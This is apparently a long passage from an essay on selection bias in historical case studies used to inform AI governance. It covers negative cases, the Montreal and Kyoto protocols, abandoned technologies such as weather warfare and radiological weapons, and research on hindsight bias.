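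Successes alone can also show that a condition isn't necessary. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, defends selecting on the dependent variable to test whether something is *necessary* for an outcome. If consensus is necessary for success, every successful regime must have had it, and one success without it refutes the claim. In the invented example, one of the ten successes had no consensus, so we can reject strict necessity without looking at any failures.

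Confirming that something is necessary is harder. Suppose all ten successes had a consensus. If half of all regimes have one and it has no effect on success, the chance of this is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so the ten cases are strong evidence that consensus is necessary. If 90% of all regimes have one, the chance is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the same cases are only weak evidence. We have to look at the failures as well to find out how common consensus is. Even if consensus is necessary, it may be far from sufficient.

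The right comparison also depends on the question. Critics of research on military deterrence complained that a well-known study by George and Smoke covered almost only failures of deterrence. George and Smoke replied that they wanted to explain why deterrence fails in different ways, for which a set of failures is appropriate. Collier and Mahoney mostly accept this, but point out that George and Smoke also used their cases to criticise deterrence theory in general, and a set of failures is a poor test of the theory.

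### Which failures to include

There are endless cases in which no treaty was signed, and most are useless for comparison. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, therefore advise researchers to choose as *negative cases* only those in which the outcome could have happened but did not.

The principle matters because irrelevant cases can create a false pattern. Suppose someone added 100 harmless products, such as Velcro, to the same 40 regimes. Nobody had any reason to want a treaty on these products, and scientists never agreed that they were dangerous, so all 100 would count as failures without consensus. The success rate with consensus would still be 25%, but the rate without it would be one in 104, or about 1%. Consensus would then seem to make success 26 times as likely, entirely because of the added products.

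Geddes found this problem in another famous argument. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and concluded that foreign military pressure helped set them off. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure Skocpol considered important. She found eight defeats in which a country was invaded or lost territory, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

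Collier and Mahoney object that Skocpol limited her argument to states without a colonial past, which excludes all of these countries. *Possible* here has to mean possible through the mechanism being studied, and Skocpol thought revolutions in former colonies worked differently.

A second objection, from *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), is that the data support Skocpol if she meant only that threats make revolution more likely. One revolution followed the eight defeats, a rate of 12.5%. The nine countries had been independent for roughly 165 years, which leaves about 65 other periods of 20 years. Two revolutions occurred in those periods, a rate of about 3%. Revolution was therefore more frequent after a defeat, even though seven of the eight defeats did not lead to one.

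The possibility principle also leaves a lot to judgment. It works best for theories that sort cases into distinct types, so a study with probabilistic hypotheses had to adapt it, as the study explains in *Appendix F*, on choosing negative cases. Under a probabilistic theory hardly anything is strictly impossible, so the researcher has to decide how unlikely an outcome must be before a case is excluded. A researcher who excludes every failed treaty because it was too unlikely to succeed will again be studying only successes.

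### How three AI governance studies chose their cases

Three studies of past technologies, all written to inform AI governance, include more failures than one might expect. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines four technologies. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by Aidinoff and Kaiser in *Issues in Science and Technology*, examines three. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) looks at attempts by scientists and companies to limit risks with little government involvement.

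| Study | Cases | Failures or non-events included | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer | Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Controls on encryption; gene-edited babies; a clause on human cloning | Clear failures despite consensus; technologies that nobody tried to govern |
| Issues in Science and Technology | Nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA, the polygraph | The polygraph; abuses of nuclear secrecy | Public oversight that went badly; self-policing that was enough |
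| Loke | Six attempts at self-governance, including two in physics and genetics that largely worked | Unsuccessful attempts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology | Fields in which nobody made an attempt |

None of the three drew its cases at random, and none includes a technology that people abandoned.

Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted cases that differed from one another. Choosing cases by how often they are cited makes sense for checking whether popular analogies hold, but it also brings any skew in the public debate into his set.

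His main lesson, which he supports with contrasting cases, is that governance needs a sustained consensus on norms. In the 1970s biologists agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had worked out safety rules, and the pause held. After 1979 the US National Security Agency and academics agreed on limited review of the academics' encryption research. The agreement later broke down, companies and the government fell out, and the export controls on encryption largely ended within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Because encryption had a consensus at one time and lacked it at another, it is better evidence for his lesson than successes alone would be.

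The encryption case also shows how much depends on when a study stops. An author writing in the early 1980s could have cited it as a success. Geddes makes the same complaint about an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman on inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961 after two years of unusually low inflation that didn't last. (Collier and Mahoney reply that Hirschman had allowed for this, in a sentence that Geddes cut from her quotation.)

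Gene editing fits Vermeer's lesson less well. Scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos for reproduction in 2015, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created gene-edited babies, which violated China's rules. Vermeer describes scientists disagreeing about whether a moratorium was useful, but that disagreement came after the announcement. So governance may have failed here despite a fair amount of consensus.

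Biological weapons, which he deliberately sets aside, are a clearer case. Nearly every country supports the international ban on them in principle. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Including biological weapons would have put at least one case in the table's cell for regimes that failed despite consensus.

Vermeer also defines a governance failure as a bad outcome caused by a breach of existing controls, so a technology with no controls can't count as a governance failure.

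Aidinoff and Kaiser fill this gap with the polygraph. American courts mostly kept it out of trials, but employers adopted it freely, and a 1983 government report estimated that more than a million tests a year took place outside the federal government. They contrast it with fingerprinting, which has had standards and expert reviews for decades.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument that oversight must extend beyond researchers relies heavily on one success. In 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held months of public meetings on recombinant DNA research. The city passed its own safety rules and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser call public participation essential to building trust there. But Cambridge also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which may help explain the industry's growth. Aidinoff and Kaiser mention similar debates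 in six other places, including Ann Arbor and Bloomington, and following what happened in each would have tested their argument much better than Cambridge alone.

Loke's method is the most transparent. Loke started with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether the case concerned a technology. Seven cases made the shortlist, and Loke dropped one for lack of information, a step that favours well-documented cases. Loke acknowledges that the scores are subjective and that much of the sample comes from biotechnology.

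Loke asks what makes self-governance more likely to occur, but it occurred in all six cases. Comparing the successful attempts with the unsuccessful ones helps to explain why self-governance succeeds, not why it occurs. Three of Loke's five factors are an obvious risk, a small industry and a threat of government action. All three were present with leaded petrol in 1924 and 1925, after the deaths at the plants, but the companies responded by defending their product. A few more cases like this would show whether the factors predict self-governance.

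Loke's cases can still refute claims that a condition is necessary for success. Szilárd persuaded other physicists to hold back their fission papers in 1939 and 1940 without any threat of regulation, so such a threat isn't necessary for voluntary restraint.

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a success, as they do with Szilárd's campaign. Loke ranks it as one of the two most successful efforts, judging it by its aim of keeping the research from Germany. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. All three studies cover nuclear research and recombinant DNA, so any agreement among them rests partly on the same few events.

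### Pairing the Montreal Protocol with Kyoto

None of the three sets includes the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. People often cite it, correctly, as proof that the world can cooperate against a technological danger. To learn why it worked, we need to compare it with a similar treaty that didn't. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) is an obvious candidate, and it also passes the possibility test, since governments negotiated it and many ratified it.

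| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had warned of the danger | Yes | Yes |
| Rich countries had to cut first | Yes | Yes |
| Main producers | A small number of chemical companies | Nearly everyone who burns fuel |
| Affordable substitutes | Within a few years, for most uses | For few uses at the time |
| Trade restrictions on countries that stayed out | Yes | No |
| Result | Production of the chemicals almost ended | The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising |

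The first two rows can't explain why the results differed. Scientific agreement may even have been weaker at Montreal, because in 1987 researchers were still establishing what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. A writer who studied only Montreal could easily have listed scientific warnings as the main lesson.

The factors in the next three rows might explain the difference, but we can't tell from one pair of treaties which factor mattered most. We would need more cases, such as a treaty on a product with few makers and no good substitute.

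Countries never agreed on a global treaty to ban leaded petrol, yet by 2021 all of them had stopped selling it for cars. It is a poor negative case for explaining why treaties form, because most of the lead fell fairly close to the roads and each government could protect its own citizens without help from the others. CFCs, by contrast, damage the ozone layer for everyone wherever they are released. Leaded petrol is still useful evidence that a harmful product can be ended without a treaty, although the phase-out, which began in the 1970s, took about half a century.

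The pairing is also a reason to check for substitutes before citing Montreal in support of an AI treaty. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, as in the CFC industry, and governments already restrict trade in those chips. But no obvious substitute offers the benefits of advanced AI without the risks. If Montreal worked because cheap substitutes were available, it is a much weaker precedent for AI than it looks.

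## Abandoned technologies and the claim that development cannot be stopped

When countries agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals were already in millions of refrigerators and spray cans. People have stopped other technologies much earlier, during design or testing, and hardly anyone remembers them. But we need these cases to judge the common claim about AI that somebody will develop any sufficiently useful technology, whatever everyone else decides.

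If the claim that development cannot be stopped means that promising technologies are always developed, one counterexample refutes it. If it means that they nearly always are, we need to know how often people have given one up. That is hard to find out, because abandoned technologies tend to drop out of the record.

### Why unbuilt technologies disappear

A technology abandoned at the planning stage may leave only a few memos, some of them secret, while one that people use leaves customers, repair manuals and lawsuits. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember new weapons and failures of arms control but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. He adds that some technologies may have been abandoned without leaving us any reason to suspect that anyone ever considered them.

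The odds formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineers seriously considered 1,000 technologies, built 700 and abandoned 300. If people remember 90% of the built technologies and 10% of the abandoned ones, they remember 630 that were built and 30 that were abandoned. Restraint then seems to happen 4.5% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

People also explain away the abandoned technologies they do remember. According to Maas, they reason that a state that dropped a powerful technology must have realised it would never work, since otherwise the state would have raced to build it. Anyone who reasons this way will never find a case of restraint, because they will take every abandoned technology as further proof that only useless ones are abandoned.

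Restraint can even produce the evidence that a technology was useless. Rick Korzekwa makes this point about nuclear power in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Technologies usually get cheaper by a roughly constant fraction each time total output doubles. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and protests raised costs and reduced the number of new plants. This gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

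If two technologies start at the same cost and get 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, the price of one that a country abandons after three doublings will be 51% of the original, and the price of one that continues for ten will be 11%. Someone who compares them later will find the abandoned technology nearly five times as expensive, and will probably conclude that it could never have competed.

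### Maas's list

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. The essay describes a few dozen of them, with many different causes:

| Apparent reason | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, invented in 1733 after about 5,000 years of weaving |
| Confusion about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which many people wrongly thought Parliament had banned |
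| Government policy | Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | Delays to India's nuclear weapons |
| Worry about risks, and treaty commitments | American cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets |
| Officials' conflicts of interest | French hovertrains |

Maas defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The flying shuttle doesn't count as restraint, because weavers who never thought of it made no decision. Maas says that genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to have driven restraint in only "a few cases". In others, the technology looked too expensive or unworkable, or its supporters lost a political fight. He argues that these cases matter too, because they show that a technology can fail to appear for reasons other than scientific impossibility.

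Nuclear weapons are the most useful example because the total number of programmes is roughly known. By Maas's count, states have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built the bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons, so 21 to 28 programmes, or 68–74%, never produced one. Fewer countries built the bomb than some people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

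The percentage depends on how seriously a state had to "consider" a bomb to be counted. If ten of the 31 programmes never got beyond discussion, leaving them out lowers the share that states abandoned to 52%. The word "abandoned" also covers different kinds of events. Sweden gave up its plans after a long domestic debate, South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and international inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the country lost a war.

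The bomb exists even though most countries held back from building it. If 35 countries each had a 70% chance of giving it up, and they decided independently, the chance that all 35 would do so is $0.7^{35}$, or about four in a million. With three countries it would be 34%. The actual decisions were linked, since some countries felt able to do without a bomb because an ally had one. So the nuclear record is good evidence that a particular country can stop, but it is little evidence about whether all countries can.

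### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. That excludes technologies that people dropped because they were unprofitable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three cases that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

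| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, for COVID-19 |

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger studies a geoengineering plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated global benefit. Publishing papers about it was taboo until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 a year by 2009. Outdoor experiments are still rare. Environmental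 groups campaigned against the two proposed between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Heninger thinks large countries won't use the technology until experiments have measured its risks, and that preventing the research therefore keeps the technology from being used.

Heninger's study of nuclear power, published by AI Impacts, compares countries that had access to the same technology. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because of stricter and frequently changing safety rules. Heninger concludes that "technological development is not inevitable". The comparison supports this conclusion for individual countries.

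In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which shows whether the vaccine works much sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes this partly to the incentives of ethics boards, which are blamed if a trial harms someone but get little credit if it saves lives.

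Korzekwa concludes from the three cases that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially if regulators enforce the norms, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. His main doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain around $10 billion a year, at most about a hundredth of the global figure. Similarly, Pfizer couldn't have captured the value of the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved.

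The cases don't fit the definition very well either. Italians who voted against reactors the year after the Chernobyl disaster were presumably worried about an accident in Italy, which would have affected them directly. Korzekwa and Heninger also think most of this restraint was a mistake. If they are right, the cases show that people can block a technology, but not that they are good at choosing the dangerous ones.

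### Rainmaking over Southeast Asia

Fear of harm did matter in the history of weather modification, though later than Maas suggests. In March 1967, in an operation called Popeye, American aircraft based in Thailand began seeding clouds to make rain fall on North Vietnam's supply routes. They had flown 2,602 missions by 1972, according to *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a newspaper report of a Pentagon official's testimony to a closed Senate hearing in 1974.

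Popeye, the secret US rainmaking program, might well be missing from every list of abandoned technologies if Senator Claiborne Pell had been less persistent. He spent years trying to find out about it. The Pentagon's research director refused to give him details because they were classified, in a reply printed by The Texas Observer (1972). In April 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that the United States had never carried out rainmaking over North Vietnam, as Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* recounts. Three months later Pell asked another official whether Laos and Thailand had approved the rainmaking projects. *1978 ENMOD Convention on the Prohibition of Military and Other Hostile Use* (2016) quotes the official's answer: "I don't wish even to admit, sir, that there were such projects."

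Maas writes that treaties ended the weather programmes of the Vietnam era, but publicity is a much better explanation. The *New York Times* exposed Operation Popeye on 3 July 1972, and the Air Force shut it down two days later, according to Historic Wings (2013), an aviation history site. Countries did not sign the treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), until 1977.

Fear did help produce the treaty. Pell said he was less worried about rainmaking itself than about what else might come out once somebody opened "Pandora's box". He and 13 other senators proposed banning geophysical warfare and research into it, and pressure from Congress helped persuade the Ford administration to negotiate.

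Weather modification was probably an easy weapon to give up. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* reports that the programme cost about $3.6 million a year, and that briefers told the senators its success was "certainly limited" and could not be verified. However, the Pentagon claimed up to 30% more rain in places, and Historic Wings calls the programme a proven success. The treaty also bans only hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, so governments may still seed clouds for farmers, and many do. Popeye is therefore weak evidence that a state would give up a weapon it knew to be decisive.

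### Radioactive dust

Cost and feasibility explain more about radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The American government began considering them in 1941. The US Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* lists two field experiments at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1948 and six tests at Dugway, Utah, between 1949 and 1952. *Radiation Releases*, from Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that the aim was a radioactive munition that aircraft could drop.

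*Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, compares radiological weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Iraq and Egypt, though the evidence for Egypt's is mostly circumstantial. At least three of these countries tested the weapons, but the book reports no evidence that anyone ever deployed them. It attributes the end of the American programme to production problems, the lack of a compelling military mission, and competition for funding, which it lost to chemical and nuclear weapons, although the absence of deployment could look like the result of a taboo. In Britain, even advocates came to accept that the weapons were inferior. Health and safety concerns contributed to the Soviet decision to abandon them, but less than other factors.

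The physics made the weapons awkward to stockpile. The material had to be intensely radioactive, so it decayed quickly. As the researchers told Kaplan, in *Death Dust*, an interview that shares the book's title, the Americans chose tantalum-182 and had no dedicated facilities for producing it, because plutonium had priority. Tantalum-182 has a half-life of about 115 days, so after a year in storage a bomb would have kept only 11% of its strength:

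$$0.5^{365/115}\approx 0.11.$$

An army would have had to keep replacing its stock, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

The programme might still have lasted longer if American intelligence had known that the Soviet Union had been working on radiological weapons since 1947. The researchers think this ignorance made further investment seem less necessary.

By Maas's definition, the abandonment of radioactive dust as a weapon is a case of restraint, since governments tested it and decided not to deploy it. By AI Impacts' definition it isn't, because concern for other people did little to stop it. The countries that gave it up mostly preferred hydrogen bombs, which is not the kind of restraint people hope for.

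The case also shows how thoroughly an abandoned technology can be forgotten. Potter and colleagues know of no comparative study of these programmes before their own, although the Soviet programme had ended by about 1958. Some inspectors who had worked in Iraq either didn't know about its radiological weapons or could barely remember them. When Kaplan asked why so few people had studied the subject, the researchers suggested that historians had concentrated on nuclear weapons and that few could read the Russian sources.

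### How much the lists prove

Both collections have their own selection bias, because they come from searches for cases of restraint. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then investigates the promising ones. Maas says that many of his cases need much further analysis and that his ratings of the strength of restraint are subjective. Neither collection lists the tempting technologies that people did build, so neither can be used to estimate how common restraint is. For example, 160 cases of restraint would be 16% of the total if there were 1,000 tempting technologies in all, but 0.16% if there were 100,000.

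The lists therefore show that people have given up technologies they had reasons to want, but how often they have done so is unknown. Maas argues that people have shown more restraint than rational self-interest would predict. That may be true, but testing it would require estimates of both how much restraint self-interest predicts and how much occurred.

Some entries may not belong on the list. Maas writes that electric cars held as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The heavy batteries of the time limited a car's range, which could by itself explain the decline. A defender of Maas's account could answer that the two explanations are connected, since a car that couldn't leave town was easily seen as unsuitable for adventurous men. But if drivers chose petrol because it took them further,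 the electric car lost in ordinary market competition. The Japanese firearms "ban" is also a doubtful entry, because the shoguns restricted guns more than they abolished them, and many villages kept some to protect their crops.

Some cases on these lists may also prove to be delays rather than abandonments, since we know only that people have given up each technology so far. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects to a revival of nuclear power to supply AI data centres, and there was little sign of that revival in Heninger's 2023 study. Russia has shown interest in a nuclear torpedo designed to spread contamination. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach to governing geoengineering as mixed so far, which is not a settled refusal. Maas's own list includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, but people plainly kept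 pursuing its goal of machine intelligence after the initiative ended.

A long delay can still be valuable if people use the time to make a technology safer. Judging that value requires knowing how long restraint usually lasts, and a list that only marks each technology as abandoned or not doesn't include this.

Maas himself doesn't think the history gives much reason for optimism about AI. He says unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI. The conditions that helped countries agree to ban weapons are mostly missing too.

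AI Impacts also argues that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount built, so a country that halved its number of nuclear reactors roughly halved its risk of an accident. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, persuading nine out of ten developers to stop might achieve very little.

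## Hindsight bias and histories that make outcomes look inevitable

The way people describe existing technologies also lends support to the claim that nobody can stop a useful one. Now that everyone has seen aeroplanes fly, it takes effort to imagine the years when well-informed people doubted that they would. This is hindsight bias, which psychologists began to measure in the 1970s.

### Fischhoff's experiments

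*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and used to raiding in the mountains, and British officers learned caution only after several defeats. The other passages were about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

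The Before group read only the passage and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Each of the four After groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying that a different one of these outcomes had happened. Three of the groups therefore read a false ending, which let Fischhoff vary the ending while keeping the evidence the same.

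Among English-speaking students, those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%, and reading that either kind of stalemate had occurred raised its estimate by about 15 points. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with different events and classes, and the estimate for the reported outcome rose in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. He called this tendency to see a reported outcome as relatively inevitable *creeping determinism*, though only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome rated it as certain.

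The ending students were given also changed which facts they considered relevant. They rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The British officers' hard lessons averaged 4.28 among students given no ending, 5.78 among those told the British had won and 4.11 among those told the Gurkhas had won. Two historians who worked from the same archive but knew of different endings would presumably select different documents from it.

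In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher chance than the Before groups had, by 9.2 points on average. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, and the average gap was 8.7 points. Telling people to disregard the outcome removed at most about a fifth of the effect, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

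Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested memory. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for the rest.

### Separating bias from learning

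Outcomes are evidence, so giving an outcome a higher probability after learning that it happened isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in question, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that the Gurkhas have won a fifth war, the judge should raise the estimate of their chances above 50%.

Suppose a historian thinks a project's chance of success was either 20% or 80%, and gives equal credence to each, so the overall estimate is 50%. The project succeeds. Success is four times as likely under the second view as under the first, so the historian should now give the second view 80% credence. The new estimate is

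$$0.8\times 80\%+0.2\times 20\%=68\%.$$

The first 18 points of the increase are learning, and only movement beyond 68% is bias. More generally, if someone's beliefs about the chance have a mean of $m$ and a variance of $v$, one success should raise the estimate to

$$m+\frac{v}{m}.$$

A historian who was certain that the chance was exactly 50% should stay at 50% after learning the outcome, just as one head doesn't change anyone's view of a coin they know to be fair. The less certain people were about the chance beforehand, the more they should learn from the outcome.

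This makes Fischhoff's first experiment hard to interpret. The rise from 33.8% to 57.2% would be correct for a reader whose beliefs about the chance of a British victory had a standard deviation of about 28 points. That much uncertainty is reasonable after reading 150 words about an obscure war.

The second and third experiments are better evidence of bias because they asked, in effect, how likely an outcome had looked beforehand. The historian's right answer to that kind of question is still 50%, regardless of what the historian has learned since. The students' answers were too high. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) similarly argues that knowing an outcome helps people plan what to do next, but can mislead them when they judge earlier decision-makers who didn't know it.

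A writer estimating whether a project like the Manhattan Project could work again can count its success as evidence, but that success doesn't justify saying that physicists in 1939 should have known it would succeed. The same person can learn from outcomes and also show hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment in which people who learned some correct values made better estimates for new items, but also misremembered their own earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been.

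### How large the bias is

In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. They calculated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7–27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome information.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average $d$ of 0.39 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.42), where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. This is close to the correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.35. It means that the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't.

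The average effect is probably somewhat smaller for historical cases. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories.

Replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average $d$ of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians in a preregistered study. They found no significant difference between the groups and a pooled $d$ of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The atlas describes the other failure in almost the same words, so that entry may be an earlier report of the Brazilian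 study.

The difference between 0.12 and 0.60 is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it might come from translation, or from how much the participants cared about a war in Nepal. The older averages may also be too high, since 83 of the 95 studies in the 2004 meta-analysis were published and journals are more likely to publish positive results, which is a form of survivorship bias. Hindsight bias is very probably real, but its size for short historical accounts is uncertain.

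### Why a known outcome seems inevitable

Roese and Vohs separate three things that people call hindsight bias. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is believing the event had to happen, and *foreseeability* is believing one could have predicted it oneself. They treat these as levels that build on one another, but admit that the evidence for this is sparse. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats the three as independent, which seems more natural because someone can believe that a particular earthquake was bound to happen and also that nobody could have predicted it.

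The impression of inevitability matters most for precedents, because hardly anyone who writes about steam engines ever made a forecast about them that they could misremember. *Hindsight bias and causal attribution* (Nestler, Blank and Von Collani, 2008) offers one explanation for this impression, called *causal model theory*. In this theory, someone who learns an outcome looks for earlier conditions that could have caused it and considers how well each one explains it. If a good explanation comes to mind easily, the outcome seems inevitable.

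Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie tested this idea in 1991 with a version of the Gurkha story. When they attributed the result to a sudden downpour in the dry season, the bias disappeared. When they attributed the British victory to the discipline of the troops, the bias was about as large as when participants were told only the outcome. Disciplined troops seem a good reason to expect a victory, but nobody could have foreseen the downpour when the war began.

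Surprising outcomes can also produce the bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Roese and Vohs also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that many causes could lead to many different futures, but tend to see only the causes that lead to a particular outcome when they look back from it. Better stories produce a stronger bias, which is a problem for historians because their readers expect a good story. The story may also give the real cause, in which case the reader learns why the outcome happened.

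### Tests of possible remedies

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

The most common advice for reducing hindsight bias is to consider how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff tested this in 1977 with descriptions of scientific experiments. People who had read the result of a first trial were too confident that further trials would repeat it, and thinking about how the research could have gone differently reduced this overconfidence. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment, with 608 people and a $d$ of 0.40 for the bias. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors who knew a patient's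 diagnosis showed less bias if they first gave a reason why each other candidate diagnosis might have been right, but some bias remained.

Considering too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students the Gurkha passage. Most of the students learned who had won, and some of those then listed ways the other side could have won. The students estimated the chances they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the outcome.

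| Ending | Alternatives requested | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | None | 48% |
| Given | None | 58% |
| Given | 2 | 54% |
| Given | 10 | 68% |

(With no ending, students rated one side or the other.)

Students asked for ten alternatives listed 8.8 on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. Listing two alternatives appears to help in the table, but that group's average did not differ significantly from either the 48% or the 58%, with about 20 students in each group.

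*Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that asking people to list 12 alternative outcomes for a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election also backfired and increased hindsight bias. The effect disappeared when people attributed the difficulty of listing alternatives to their own lack of knowledge. A writer who can't think of another way the history of the transistor could have gone should probably also attribute this to a lack of knowledge, and ask someone who has studied it.

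Roese and Vohs say that considering alternatives consistently reduces hindsight bias, as long as people stop at two or three. That seems too generous, since a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. But combining effective and ineffective remedies could hide one that works.

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more encouraging result. People who knew an outcome gave it an average chance of 59% in hindsight, then 49% when asked for their view in foresight, a drop as large as the usual hindsight bias. Answering both questions may have helped them see that the questions were different. Fischhoff's students answered only one, so they had to work this out for themselves.

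### Whig history and the linear story of invention

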